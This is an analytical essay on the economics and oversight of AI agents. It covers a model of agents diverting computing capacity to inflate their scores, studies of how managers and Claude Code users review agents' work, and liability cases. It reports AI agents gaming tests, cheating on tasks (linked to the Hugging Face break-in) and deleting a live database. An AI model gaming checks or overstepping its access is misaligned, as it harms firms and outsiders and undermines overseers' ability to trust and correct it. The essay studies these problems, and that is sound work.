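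The owner knows exactly what the agent values, so an inspection would uncover no hidden aims. But the owner can't enforce how the agent uses the computing capacity, or reverse the agent's decision afterwards. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner has formal authority and the agent has real authority.

The agent values the firm's profit as well as its score. Pinter suggests that it might do so because the firm's revenue pays for its computing budget. If the agent diverts anything, it stops at the point where

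*mΠₐ = ψ / (b₀ + b)*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Π* | The firm's profit, before any loss that hits the whole economy |
| *Πₐ* | The extra profit from one more unit of useful computing |
| *m* | The share of its profit that the firm can expect to keep, allowing for such a loss |
| *ψ* | The weight that the agent gives to its score |
| *b* | The capacity that the agent diverts |
| *b₀* | How quickly easy points run out. Once the agent has diverted *b₀*, a further unit earns half as much as the first did |

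The left side is the profit the firm can expect to lose if the agent diverts a little more, and the right side is the agent's gain in score. The agent keeps diverting as long as the gain is larger than the loss.

For example, a firm might have one unit of capacity, with *mΠₐ* fixed at 0.4 and *b₀* at 0.1. If *ψ* is 0.08, then *b₀* + *b* must equal 0.08/0.4 = 0.20, so the agent diverts 0.10. If the owner pays for verification that lowers *ψ* to 0.06, the sum falls to 0.15 and the agent diverts 0.05, so reducing the weight on the score by a quarter halves diversion. At a *ψ* of 0.04, the agent still has the misaligned aim of raising its score but diverts nothing.

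*mΠₐ* would fall below 0.4 as the agent moves capacity back into useful work, because each further unit there adds less profit. If all firms verify more, they also produce more and compete for the same workers, which raises wages and makes useful AI work even less profitable. With the production figures that Pinter uses in most of the one-sector examples, diversion in the illustration would fall to about 0.055 if one firm verified more and to about 0.056 if they all did. Verification would therefore still reduce diversion, but by slightly less than the simple sum suggests.

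### How wages restrain the agents

The same mechanism limits how far diversion can go. Suppose agents throughout the economy start to neglect their work. Firms then have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers. The number of people looking for work has not changed, so wages fall until firms hire them all. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives an agent that values profit more reason to do it.

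With the same production figures, halving useful computing in every firm would reduce output and wages by about 13% and raise the value of one more unit of useful computing by about 74%. Most of this increase comes from scarcity within each firm, which would raise the value by 59% even if wages stayed the same. Total profits would still fall, and because wages would be lower, workers would bear part of the cost of restraining the agents.

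All this depends on Pinter's assumptions that the agent gives some weight to profit and knows enough about wages and revenue to compare profit with its score. An agent that valued only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. The coding agents that bypassed their own libraries in Microsoft's experiment had a test to pass and no apparent stake in a firm's profit, so a fall in programmers' pay would probably not have changed what they did.

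Handing more tasks to AI does not necessarily increase diversion. In one version of the model, Pinter reduces labour's share of the tasks from 65% to 55% while computing capacity stays the same. Wages then restrain agents less, but useful AI work becomes more valuable because AI can do more of the job. Diversion falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6% and output rises by about 5%, while wages fall by about 11%. If firms responded by buying more capacity, the fall in diversion could be smaller or disappear.

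### A shared loss and two stable outcomes

Diversion can also harm firms other than the agent's owner. In the model, it raises the chance of a common loss, which destroys part of everybody's output. If *X* is the total amount that agents divert, the chance of this loss is

*q = 1 − e^(−ξX)*

where *ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is. People keep a share *ρ* of their income if the loss occurs, so the share they can expect to keep is *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

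The loss reduces profits but leaves the agent's score unchanged. A coding agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a failure of shared computer systems later wipes out the firm's sales. So when agents expect a lot of diversion elsewhere, profit becomes less attractive to them than the score, and they divert more themselves. This counteracts the restraint that wages and scarcity place on diversion.

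Pinter measures the strength of this feedback with *Γ*, the further diversion that one extra unit of diversion causes by raising the common risk. The effects of a small disturbance die away if *Γ* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. In a deliberately severe example, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, three levels of diversion are consistent with what agents expect. The other figures in the table follow from the paper's formulas.

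| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Share of profit that firms expect to keep | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | *Γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% | 0.58 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 92% | 1.37 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% | 0.38 |

The agents have the same aims in all three cases and differ only in how much diversion they expect. If they expect 20%, they divert about 17%. Once they expect 17%, they divert even less, and diversion eventually settles at 3%. If they start by expecting 50%, they divert about 56%, and diversion climbs to 87%. Starting expectations below 35% lead to the 3% outcome and those above it lead to the 87% outcome, so a small disturbance would move the economy away from the 35% outcome.

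This could make high diversion hard to reverse if oversight comes late. In the example, both stable outcomes are possible when *ψ* is between about 0.017 and 0.027. If agents' aims worsened until *ψ* passed 0.027, only the high-diversion outcome would remain. Bringing *ψ* back to just under 0.027 would not restore the low-diversion outcome, because agents would still expect the others to divert. If expectations adjust step by step in this way, firms would have to get *ψ* below 0.017, almost 40% lower, before diversion fell back. Pinter does not claim that real economies adjust like this, since the model describes possible outcomes and not how an economy moves between them.

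The model has two stable outcomes only under strong assumptions. The feedback disappears if the common loss reduces the agent's score by the same proportion as profit. Agents must also judge the risk in the whole economy and care less about profit as a result. An agent processing invoices may do neither.

### Too much AI, or too little

Before the agents act, owners decide how much capacity to buy. Pinter compares their decision with the one that would be best for people as a whole, assuming nobody can control the agents directly.

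When the model has a single industry, owners buy too much computing power. Each owner allows for diversion by the firm's own agent but takes wages and the risk of a common loss as given. When all firms expand, they bid up wages, and their agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. This raises the risk of a common loss, which encourages further diversion and threatens everyone's income. No owner takes this threat into account, because one firm barely affects the overall risk.

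In Pinter's example, owners install 1.00 units of capacity when 0.86 would be best. Their agents divert about a third of it, and a common loss would destroy half of output. At the level owners choose, one more unit takes 0.200 from people's welfare and adds only 0.141. By the paper's formulas, about three-quarters of this gap comes directly from the higher chance of a loss, a fifth from wages, and the rest from agents' weaker incentive to do useful work. The wage part disappears if owners hire their workers before the agents decide how to use the capacity, but the other two parts, which are due to common risk, remain.

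The conclusion can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose one makes software, the other makes consumer devices, and people want both together. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. Its price rises, useful work on software pays better, and the AI agents in the software industry divert less computing power.

In Pinter's two-industry example, software agents divert 61% of their capacity and device agents divert only 0.25%. Each added unit of device capacity reduces total diversion by 0.021 units. People would gain from more device capacity than owners choose to buy, because device makers don't count the extra useful work their expansion brings about in software firms. Each added unit of software capacity increases total diversion by 0.634 units and leaves people worse off.

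The paper then varies the weight that agents in the two industries give to their scores. More device capacity raises welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations, but reduces total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 where welfare rises, the extra output outweighs the added risk. The result is less robust to other changes. It disappears if customers can easily substitute devices for software, because a shortage of software then no longer raises its price enough. It can also reverse if device agents take longer to run out of easy ways to improve their scores.

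A charge on AI capacity therefore helps or harms depending on which industry pays it. In the example, a small charge on software firms raises welfare, while one on device makers lowers it. The same charge on all industries, set at 10% of the average cost of adding capacity, still helps slightly, and is worth about as much to people as a 0.047% increase in consumption. Pinter warns that setting rates by industry would require precise data.

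### Verification and harm to other firms

Firms can also pay for verification, which in the model reduces the weight the agent gives to its score. Pinter's example is hidden tests, which make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that only looks finished. The model assumes that verification works and that more of it always works better. In Microsoft's experiment, tests that the agents could run without limit had the opposite effect, so verification in practice could raise *ψ* if the agent can see what the firm checks.

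An obvious reason to expect firms to verify their agents too little is that some of the harm falls on others. Suppose 100 firms rely on the same online service, and an outage would cost each of them $1 million. One firm could pay $5,000 to verify its agent, which would lower the chance of an outage by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that firm would save $1,000 and the other 99 would save $99,000 in total. The firm has no financial reason to pay, although the group would save twenty times the cost.

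Real agents have harmed outsiders while trying to score well on tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was that agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks by looking up solutions.

But firms can also buy too much verification, because it affects wages. Without a common risk, each owner buys verification until the last dollar spent brings in one dollar of extra profit at current wages. When all owners do this, useful production expands and wages rise. The direct effect of higher wages is just to move income from owners to workers, but they also make useful work less rewarding for the agents, which undoes part of the reduction in diversion. The last dollar then produces less than the owners expected, and people would be slightly better off if all firms verified a little less.

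A shared risk has the opposite effect, since more verification makes a loss less likely and so also encourages useful work. Either effect can be larger. In Pinter's worked example, agents divert 37% of capacity and there is about a 4% chance of losing half of output. By the paper's formulas, the benefit from lower risk is about four times the cost from wages, so firms in the example verify too little. If the chance of a loss were nearer 1%, the two effects would roughly cancel.

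Pinter gets a clearer result for firms that move some spending from capacity to verification. In the earlier illustration, the firm had one unit of capacity, of which 0.90 went into useful work and 0.10 into the agent's score. Suppose all firms reduce capacity to 0.95 and use the savings to lower *ψ* from 0.08 to 0.06.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 1.00 | 0.95 |
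| Weight on the score, *ψ* | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Useful work | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Diversion | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The firms give up only computing power that the agents were diverting, so useful work stays the same at first, and so do output and wages. The wage effect that made verification less effective on its own therefore doesn't arise. Lower diversion then reduces the common risk, which protects people's income and encourages a little more useful work.

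The proof applies to a small shift that all firms make together, starting from the mix of capacity and verification that each found most profitable. At that point, moving a little money from one to the other costs an owner almost nothing. The proof also requires that agents are diverting something, that there is a common risk, and that the feedback *Γ* is below 1. Without the common risk there is no gain, because owners have already balanced the other costs and benefits. Under these conditions the shift also helps in a two-industry economy, even in an industry where more capacity alone would raise welfare.

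A government subsidy for verification might not have the same result, because firms could spend more on verification without cutting capacity. Pinter notes that such a policy needs its own calculation. The model's result is still a reason to judge verification and the amount of AI together. A firm that doubles both its number of agents and its verification budget may look as careful as before, but it could have spent some of the money for the new agents on checking the ones it already had.

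### Estimates from four language models

Nobody has measured how much capacity firms' agents divert or how likely a common loss is. To get a sense of plausible values, Pinter had four language models (Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5) each assess an imaginary British economy three times. The economy has 10,000 identical software firms, whose coding agents work a total of ten million hours a year.

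The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss. Pinter put the twelve sets of central estimates into the model of the economy and calculated the outcomes.

| | Range across the twelve assessments |
|---|---|
| Diversion without a common risk (answer) | 1% to 6.5% |
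| Chance of a common loss at 10% diversion (answer) | 0.5% to 2.5% |
| Income kept after a loss (answer) | 80% to 90% |
| Diversion with the common risk (calculated) | 1.0% to 6.6% |
| Chance of a common loss (calculated) | 0.1% to 1.3% |

Each set of answers leads to a single outcome with low diversion. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, so on these figures the feedback that could create two stable outcomes has little effect. The expected loss (the chance of a loss times its size) is about 0.01% to 0.24% of income a year. The useful work that agents leave undone costs more, up to about 0.7% of output.

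These results mostly reflect the models' predictions that diversion would be low, rather than measurements of it. The calculation adds the small effect of common risk. The models' answers also differed on what counts as diversion, with some describing the manipulation of tests inside a firm and others describing interference with systems that firms share. Pinter also had to choose several figures that the models were not asked about, including how quickly easy points run out, and could not confirm which model versions had answered.

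The twelve assessments also contain less information than twelve independent ones would, because asking one model three times mostly produced the same opinion. All six from Claude and GPT put diversion without common risk at about 1% or 2%, while all six from Gemini and Grok put it between 4% and 6.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were also the two models that cheated in more than half of their runs in Gray Swan's tests. That may be a coincidence, because the question was about an imaginary agent, not the model answering it.

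The models' more pessimistic answers lead to very different results. In two of the 36 scenarios the models also supplied, the calculated chance of a common loss is 68% and 83%. Pinter could produce three possible outcomes, as in the severe example, by combining values from within the ranges that one GPT response gave. No model had proposed that combination, and the exercise does not show how likely it is.

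A firm could start to replace these opinions with data by logging how its agents use computing time and having people classify a random sample of the logs. It could then change the agents' tests or rewards and see whether diversion changes. Pinter suggests using such data to estimate the model.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is hidden information. Owners in the model know *ψ* and can predict exactly how much their agents will divert, but a real buyer may know neither. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents disrupt the trust that lets people rely on experts who understand more than they do. An owner without that trust would have to decide how much to spend on verification without knowing how much the agent needed it. If the agent could also hide its diversion, the owner might see good scores and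 conclude that verification had worked.

Firms in the model also can't choose among AI providers. Some AI models cheated far less than others in Gray Swan's tests, so a real firm might reduce diversion more cheaply by switching to another AI model than by checking the one it has. Pinter suggests that the ability to switch could discipline agents alongside wages and prices. This would work only if buyers could tell which agents divert less, so this omission is connected to the first. Switching could also add to the common risk if most firms moved to the same trusted AI model.

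One extension of the model comes close to this situation by letting a single AI controller direct the agents of many firms. The controller is large enough to take into account that diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, which makes diversion cheaper, and that it puts all its clients' profits at risk, which is a reason to hold back. Having fewer controllers can therefore increase or reduce diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

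The model also excludes ordinary mistakes. A failed attempt to fix a program counts as useful work, because the agent was trying to do its job. The PocketOS deletion was probably a mistake of this kind, and neither lower wages nor a smaller *ψ* would have prevented it.

No firm in the model can produce anything without AI. A firm can buy less capacity but can't give the work back to employees, so the model can't show when distrust would lead firms to abandon their agents. In a version that runs over many years, a common loss reduces the use of AI. The loss takes 20% of people's income, so they invest 20% less, and the next year's AI capacity is 20% smaller. Useful computing is scarcer, diversion falls from 10% of capacity to 7.5%, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. But people cut back only because they are poorer, and they trust the agents as much as before. As their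 incomes recover, they buy the capacity back, and diversion and risk rise again.

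## Managers who review the work of AI agents

In Pinter's model, a firm that pays for verification gets it. In an office, verification often means that a manager reads a document and approves it, and the firm sees the approval but not how carefully she read. The firm has then delegated the checking to the manager, which creates a moral hazard of its own. In January 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), ran an experiment to test whether managers check an AI's work less carefully when they regard the AI as an employee.

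### Alex, ALEX-3 and an AI tool

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a study that recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources from the United States, Canada and the European Union. It reports that 31% of them already described AI as a teammate or employee, and that 23% worked for firms that listed AI agents on their organization charts.

Each manager received five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, that contained planted errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), describes three versions of the task that differed only in the stated author. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the drafts, some that a human employee they supervised had written them, and the rest that the author was "ALEX-3, an AI employee" whom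 they supervised. The experiment produced 813 reliable responses.

Across the full sample, the stated author made no statistically significant difference. The researchers found effects among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organization charts, but little evidence of any among other managers. According to the researchers' abstract in MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), managers in the first group who thought an "AI employee" had written the drafts caught 16% fewer errors and made 44% more requests for additional review than those who thought an "AI tool" had. They also held themselves less accountable for errors and the AI more accountable.

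### A result from about 190 managers

The lack of an average effect is consistent with the subgroup result. If the label made no difference to 77% of managers and reduced the errors caught by 16% among the other 23%, the average reduction would be less than 4%, which is probably too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

But the subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 reliable responses came from such firms, the subgroup contained about 187 managers, or 62 for each label. With groups of that size, a difference must be about half a standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly twice what the full sample needed. Significant results from small groups also tend to exaggerate the size of a difference, because a smaller estimate would not have reached significance.

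Outsiders also can't tell whether the researchers chose this subgroup in advance, because the detailed analysis plan is not public. According to the registration, they balanced the three groups by field, by how often managers reviewed other people's work and by how often they used AI, but not by whether the managers' firms had agents on the chart. Researchers who test ten unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there. The three findings fit together, which counts in their favour, but they come from the same people and so aren't independent confirmations.

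The researchers assigned the labels at random, but firms chose whether to put agents on their organization charts. Those firms may already have been more enthusiastic about AI, or their managers may have seen agents do good work. The experiment can therefore show that a label changed how these managers reviewed documents, but not that the chart made them susceptible to the label. This design does not support the conclusion by Wiles and her colleagues that giving agents formal roles affects the quality of oversight.

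Some summaries make the result look stronger than it is. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the reduction as 18% and doesn't mention the subgroup. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also describes the effect as if it applied to everyone who saw the label. I would treat the 16% as a plausible hypothesis that needs a larger test on managers from such firms. The full sample is better evidence that most managers don't check a document much more or less carefully just because they believe an AI wrote it.

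### A spreadsheet called Steve

Wiles explains the possible effect with the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in her own spreadsheet thinks she made it. If she started calling the spreadsheet Steve, she might come to believe Steve had made it, Wiles said in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. One manager described something similar at a firm with an agent named Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

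Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who must approve everything an agent writes keeps formal authority over it. But any error she misses goes out as the agent wrote it, so the firm loses real authority over that part of the document to the agent. If the manager expects the agent to get the blame for errors, she gains less from finding them and so puts less effort into looking for them.

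The agent now has real authority but no job or pay to lose. Matthew Kropp, who led the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that nobody can hire or fire an AI or give it a performance review. When a manager finds a clerk's mistake, she can coach him or hold back his raise, and he will probably make fewer mistakes next month. Correcting an agent's mistake may improve only that one document, so she has less reason to look for mistakes.

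This can't be the whole explanation, because nobody can punish an AI tool either, yet managers in the subgroup found more of the tool's errors. The difference seems to depend on whom the manager holds responsible. People who manage humans tend to assume a subordinate's mistake is also their own, Wiles said in The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), and they seem to feel the same about a tool. With an AI employee, they could blame the technical team or the executives who had wanted AI employees.

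A manager may check an AI agent's work too little even without being biased. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who weighs the effort of checking against her own benefit from it. Because her interests differ from the firm's, she may rationally check less than the firm would like. A tiny difference in her ability to check can also cause a large change in what she does.

A change in blame could have a similarly abrupt effect. Suppose a budget has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and reading it carefully takes effort that the manager values at $20. If missing the error would cost her $300 of her bonus, reading saves her an average of $30, so she reads. If half the blame goes to the agent, reading saves her only $15, so she doesn't read, even though the error would cost the firm just as much.

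A manager could feel less responsible for an AI agent's work while her firm still blames her if it causes harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that people may hold an employee disproportionately responsible for a harmful outcome when the employee was working with an AI.

### More review and less scrutiny

The managers who found fewer errors also asked more often for somebody else to check the documents. If they had simply trusted ALEX-3 more, they would probably have asked less often. Wiles told HCAMag that their attitude was "it's already not my job".

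Managers also ask for fewer reviews when reviews are costly. According to Krass, 98% of managers in the control group asked for another review when told it would be free, and 45% did when told it would be costly. The 44% increase presumably came mostly from requests for costly reviews, since a rate of 98% can't rise by 44%.

A hypothetical example shows how a firm can pay for more review without catching more errors. Suppose 100 documents contain one error each, and a manager who thinks an AI tool wrote them finds 50. She sends 45 of the documents, chosen at random, to a colleague, who finds half of the errors still in them. If she instead thinks an AI employee wrote the documents, she finds 16% fewer errors (42) and sends her colleague 44% more documents (about 65). Together they catch about 61 errors in both cases.

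| | AI tool | AI employee, careful colleague | AI employee, colleague as careless as the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the manager finds | 50 | 42 | 42 |
| Documents sent for a second review | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Further errors the colleague finds | 11 | 19 | 16 |
| Total errors found | 61 | 61 | 58 |

The firm pays for 20 more reviews but finds no more errors if the colleague is careful, and finds fewer errors if the label affects him too. He might also read less carefully because he assumes the manager has already read the document, and she might read less carefully because she knows he will read it too.

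A firm that counts reviews would think its oversight was improving, because its records show how many reviews it requested but not how carefully managers reviewed each document. In the terms used to compare delegates, the oversight cost *O* rises while the expected loss *L* stays the same or also rises.

### Approving and interrupting in Claude Code

Wiles and her colleagues observed managers working with invented documents for 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows people doing their own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over hundreds of sessions. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in more than 40%.

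Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, so they have not necessarily given up oversight.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the figures are also consistent with users being no more watchful than before. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. In an extreme case, people would interrupt only when approval is automatic, and always at the same rate. Doubling the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40% would then raise interruptions from 5% of turns to 10%, slightly more than Anthropic observed. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take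 on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. To tell whether users are neglectful or watchful, we would need to know how often they failed to interrupt when the agent made a serious mistake.

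Anthropic later ran a similar test of approvals rather than interruptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. So Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

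Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. The requests may also be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a short, routine-looking command may not show what the script it runs will do.

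The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than somebody like Crane, whose company's data was at risk. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Whichever effect was larger, the testers missed so much when approving each step that users who give up step-by-step approval may lose little protection. But watching the agent may not work better, because a person can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file but probably not one that deletes a database in nine seconds.

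Office managers may find it harder than programmers to switch from approving an agent's work to watching the agent. As Anthropic points out, people can test and compare code before releasing it. Managers can't test a job description this way, and if they have to know as much as its author to check it, they can't save much time by watching instead.

### Review that catches more errors

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that approving every action is becoming hard to sustain. It lists alternatives, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts, marking irreversible actions and redirecting an agent mid-task. Some evidence supports reviewing plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently read and judge the plans, though many may reject a plan because they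 prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

An automated check can handle the routine decisions. The "auto mode" in Anthropic's Claude Code uses a classifier, an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky. In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

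Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August, so it has an interest in this result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

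Human review can also be more useful when there are fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions when she sees five requests a day but only 10% when she sees 300. If a filter sent her only five requests a day, and those included 90% of the dangerous actions, she would catch 72% of all dangerous actions. Restricting an agent's access and tasks also reduces the number of decisions that need human review.

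How a firm presents the agent's work also affects how well people review it. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long display of the agent's steps with summaries in between. More detailed records therefore don't guarantee closer inspection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people relied less blindly on AI when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that warnings and other checking aids often help people detect errors. But much of this research uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so the gains may be smaller in a busy office.

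A better display won't help if the manager has no reason to look at it. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a reward for checking makes workers less inclined to pass on AI output unread, although the effect varies with their abilities. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) recommends treating agents more like employees. This seems to contradict Wiles, but Fuller also wants explicit accountability and people who remain responsible for oversight, so they disagree mainly about the employee label. Wiles's experiment did not test whether naming an owner would have made managers in the subgroup read more carefully.

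*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. This would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on how many documents her team finishes. The paper also suggests checking whether reviews take less time while the approval rate stays the same. This is easy to measure but ambiguous, because a manager may read faster as she gains experience, and a better agent may need less checking.

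A firm could measure scrutiny more directly by planting errors, as both experiments did. If managers approve 95% of an agent's documents and catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the firm knows it can't rely on the approvals. It would need to keep a list of the planted errors so that, before the documents go out, it can remove any that managers missed.

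## Liability, insurance and official rules for firms that deploy agents

A manager who expects an AI agent to get the blame has less reason to read its work carefully. Her firm is in a similar position if somebody else bears the cost of the agent's mistakes, and liability law can move that cost back to the firm. In the earlier example of unchecked invoices, 1% contained an error, each error cost the firm $100 and a supplier $150, and a check that caught every error cost $2. If the firm expects to pay a share *s* of the supplier's loss, leaving out the check costs it

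*0.01 × (100 + 150s) = 1 + 1.5s*

dollars per invoice, so checking saves it money only if *s* is above two-thirds. That share depends on how likely the supplier is to notice the error, make a claim and win. Winning may be easier if a person made the mistake.

### Employees and tools

In common-law countries such as the United States and Canada, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Supervision still saves the employer money when it prevents a harm that the employer would have to pay for.

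A firm that uses a tool is usually liable for its own carelessness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in its analysis of a 2025 AI bill, cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill in the management of their property". The victim must show that the firm chose, set up or monitored the tool carelessly, or else bring a claim against the manufacturer for a defective product.

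Suppose a clerk carelessly sends a supplier's bank details to a fraudster. The supplier can claim from the clerk's employer by proving that the clerk was careless. If an AI agent sends them, the supplier may have to find out how the firm tested the agent and what access it had, which is difficult from outside. Replacing the clerk could therefore reduce the firm's expected loss (*L*) without making the mistake any rarer, so the firm would gain from weaker liability rather than better control. There is no such gain where the firm has promised to do something, such as pay an invoice, because it still owes the money whether a clerk or an agent lost the invoice.

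AI agents do not fit the legal definition of an agent. The Restatement, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software is not a legal person and can't consent. Some scholars would still extend the employment rules to it. Kolt cites a 2023 article by Mihailis Diamantis that proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI.

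Even then, courts would have to decide what counts as the agent's job, because employers are generally not liable for what employees do outside their jobs. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platforms or methods are acceptable, so it is hard to tell what would fall outside the agent's job.

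### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a false statement by a chatbot that answered customers' questions. Such a chatbot is a simpler system than an AI agent.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

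Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". As Air Canada worded it, the argument would also have excused the airline for false statements by its human staff.

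The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

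Moffatt did not have to prove how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. The contradiction between the chatbot and the linked page was enough, since the airline offered no evidence of the care it had taken. The ruling gives firms a reason to keep such evidence, but it sets no standard for how much testing is sufficient. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so a firm that submitted suitable terms and evidence of its care might have won.

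The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The fares, charges and taxes that it lists actually give damages of $670.88, because it made two $10 errors in addition.)

Such a small sum gives an airline little reason to test a chatbot. Moffatt exchanged emails with the airline for months and then argued the case without a lawyer, and many customers would have given up. Suppose the same false answer costs 1,000 travellers $650 each, and 20 of them pursue a claim and win $800. The travellers lose $650,000 and the airline pays $16,000. If $50,000 of testing would have prevented the error, the airline saves money by not testing, before counting bad publicity and its own legal costs.

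The Air Canada representative who admitted the error said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. That was a year before the ruling, so if Air Canada did update it, it did so because of a complaint rather than because it had been held liable.

### California's rule on autonomous harm

California's AB 316 rules out the defence that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. In October 2025, the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced that the governor had signed her bill (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts notes that the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and that some AI developers had tried to use the defence.

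California's Civil Code section 1714.46 now bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers firms that deploy agents as well as the companies that build them.

AB 316 doesn't make a firm pay for everything its agent does. A defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the victim still needs a legal ground for the claim, such as the firm's lack of ordinary care. According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature, senators amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

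If a car rental firm had sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS could not have blamed the agent's autonomy, but it could have argued that nobody would have expected an agent working on a test system to find a forgotten token and delete the live database. That argument was plausible in April 2026, but it weakens each time a firm publishes an account of a similar deletion.

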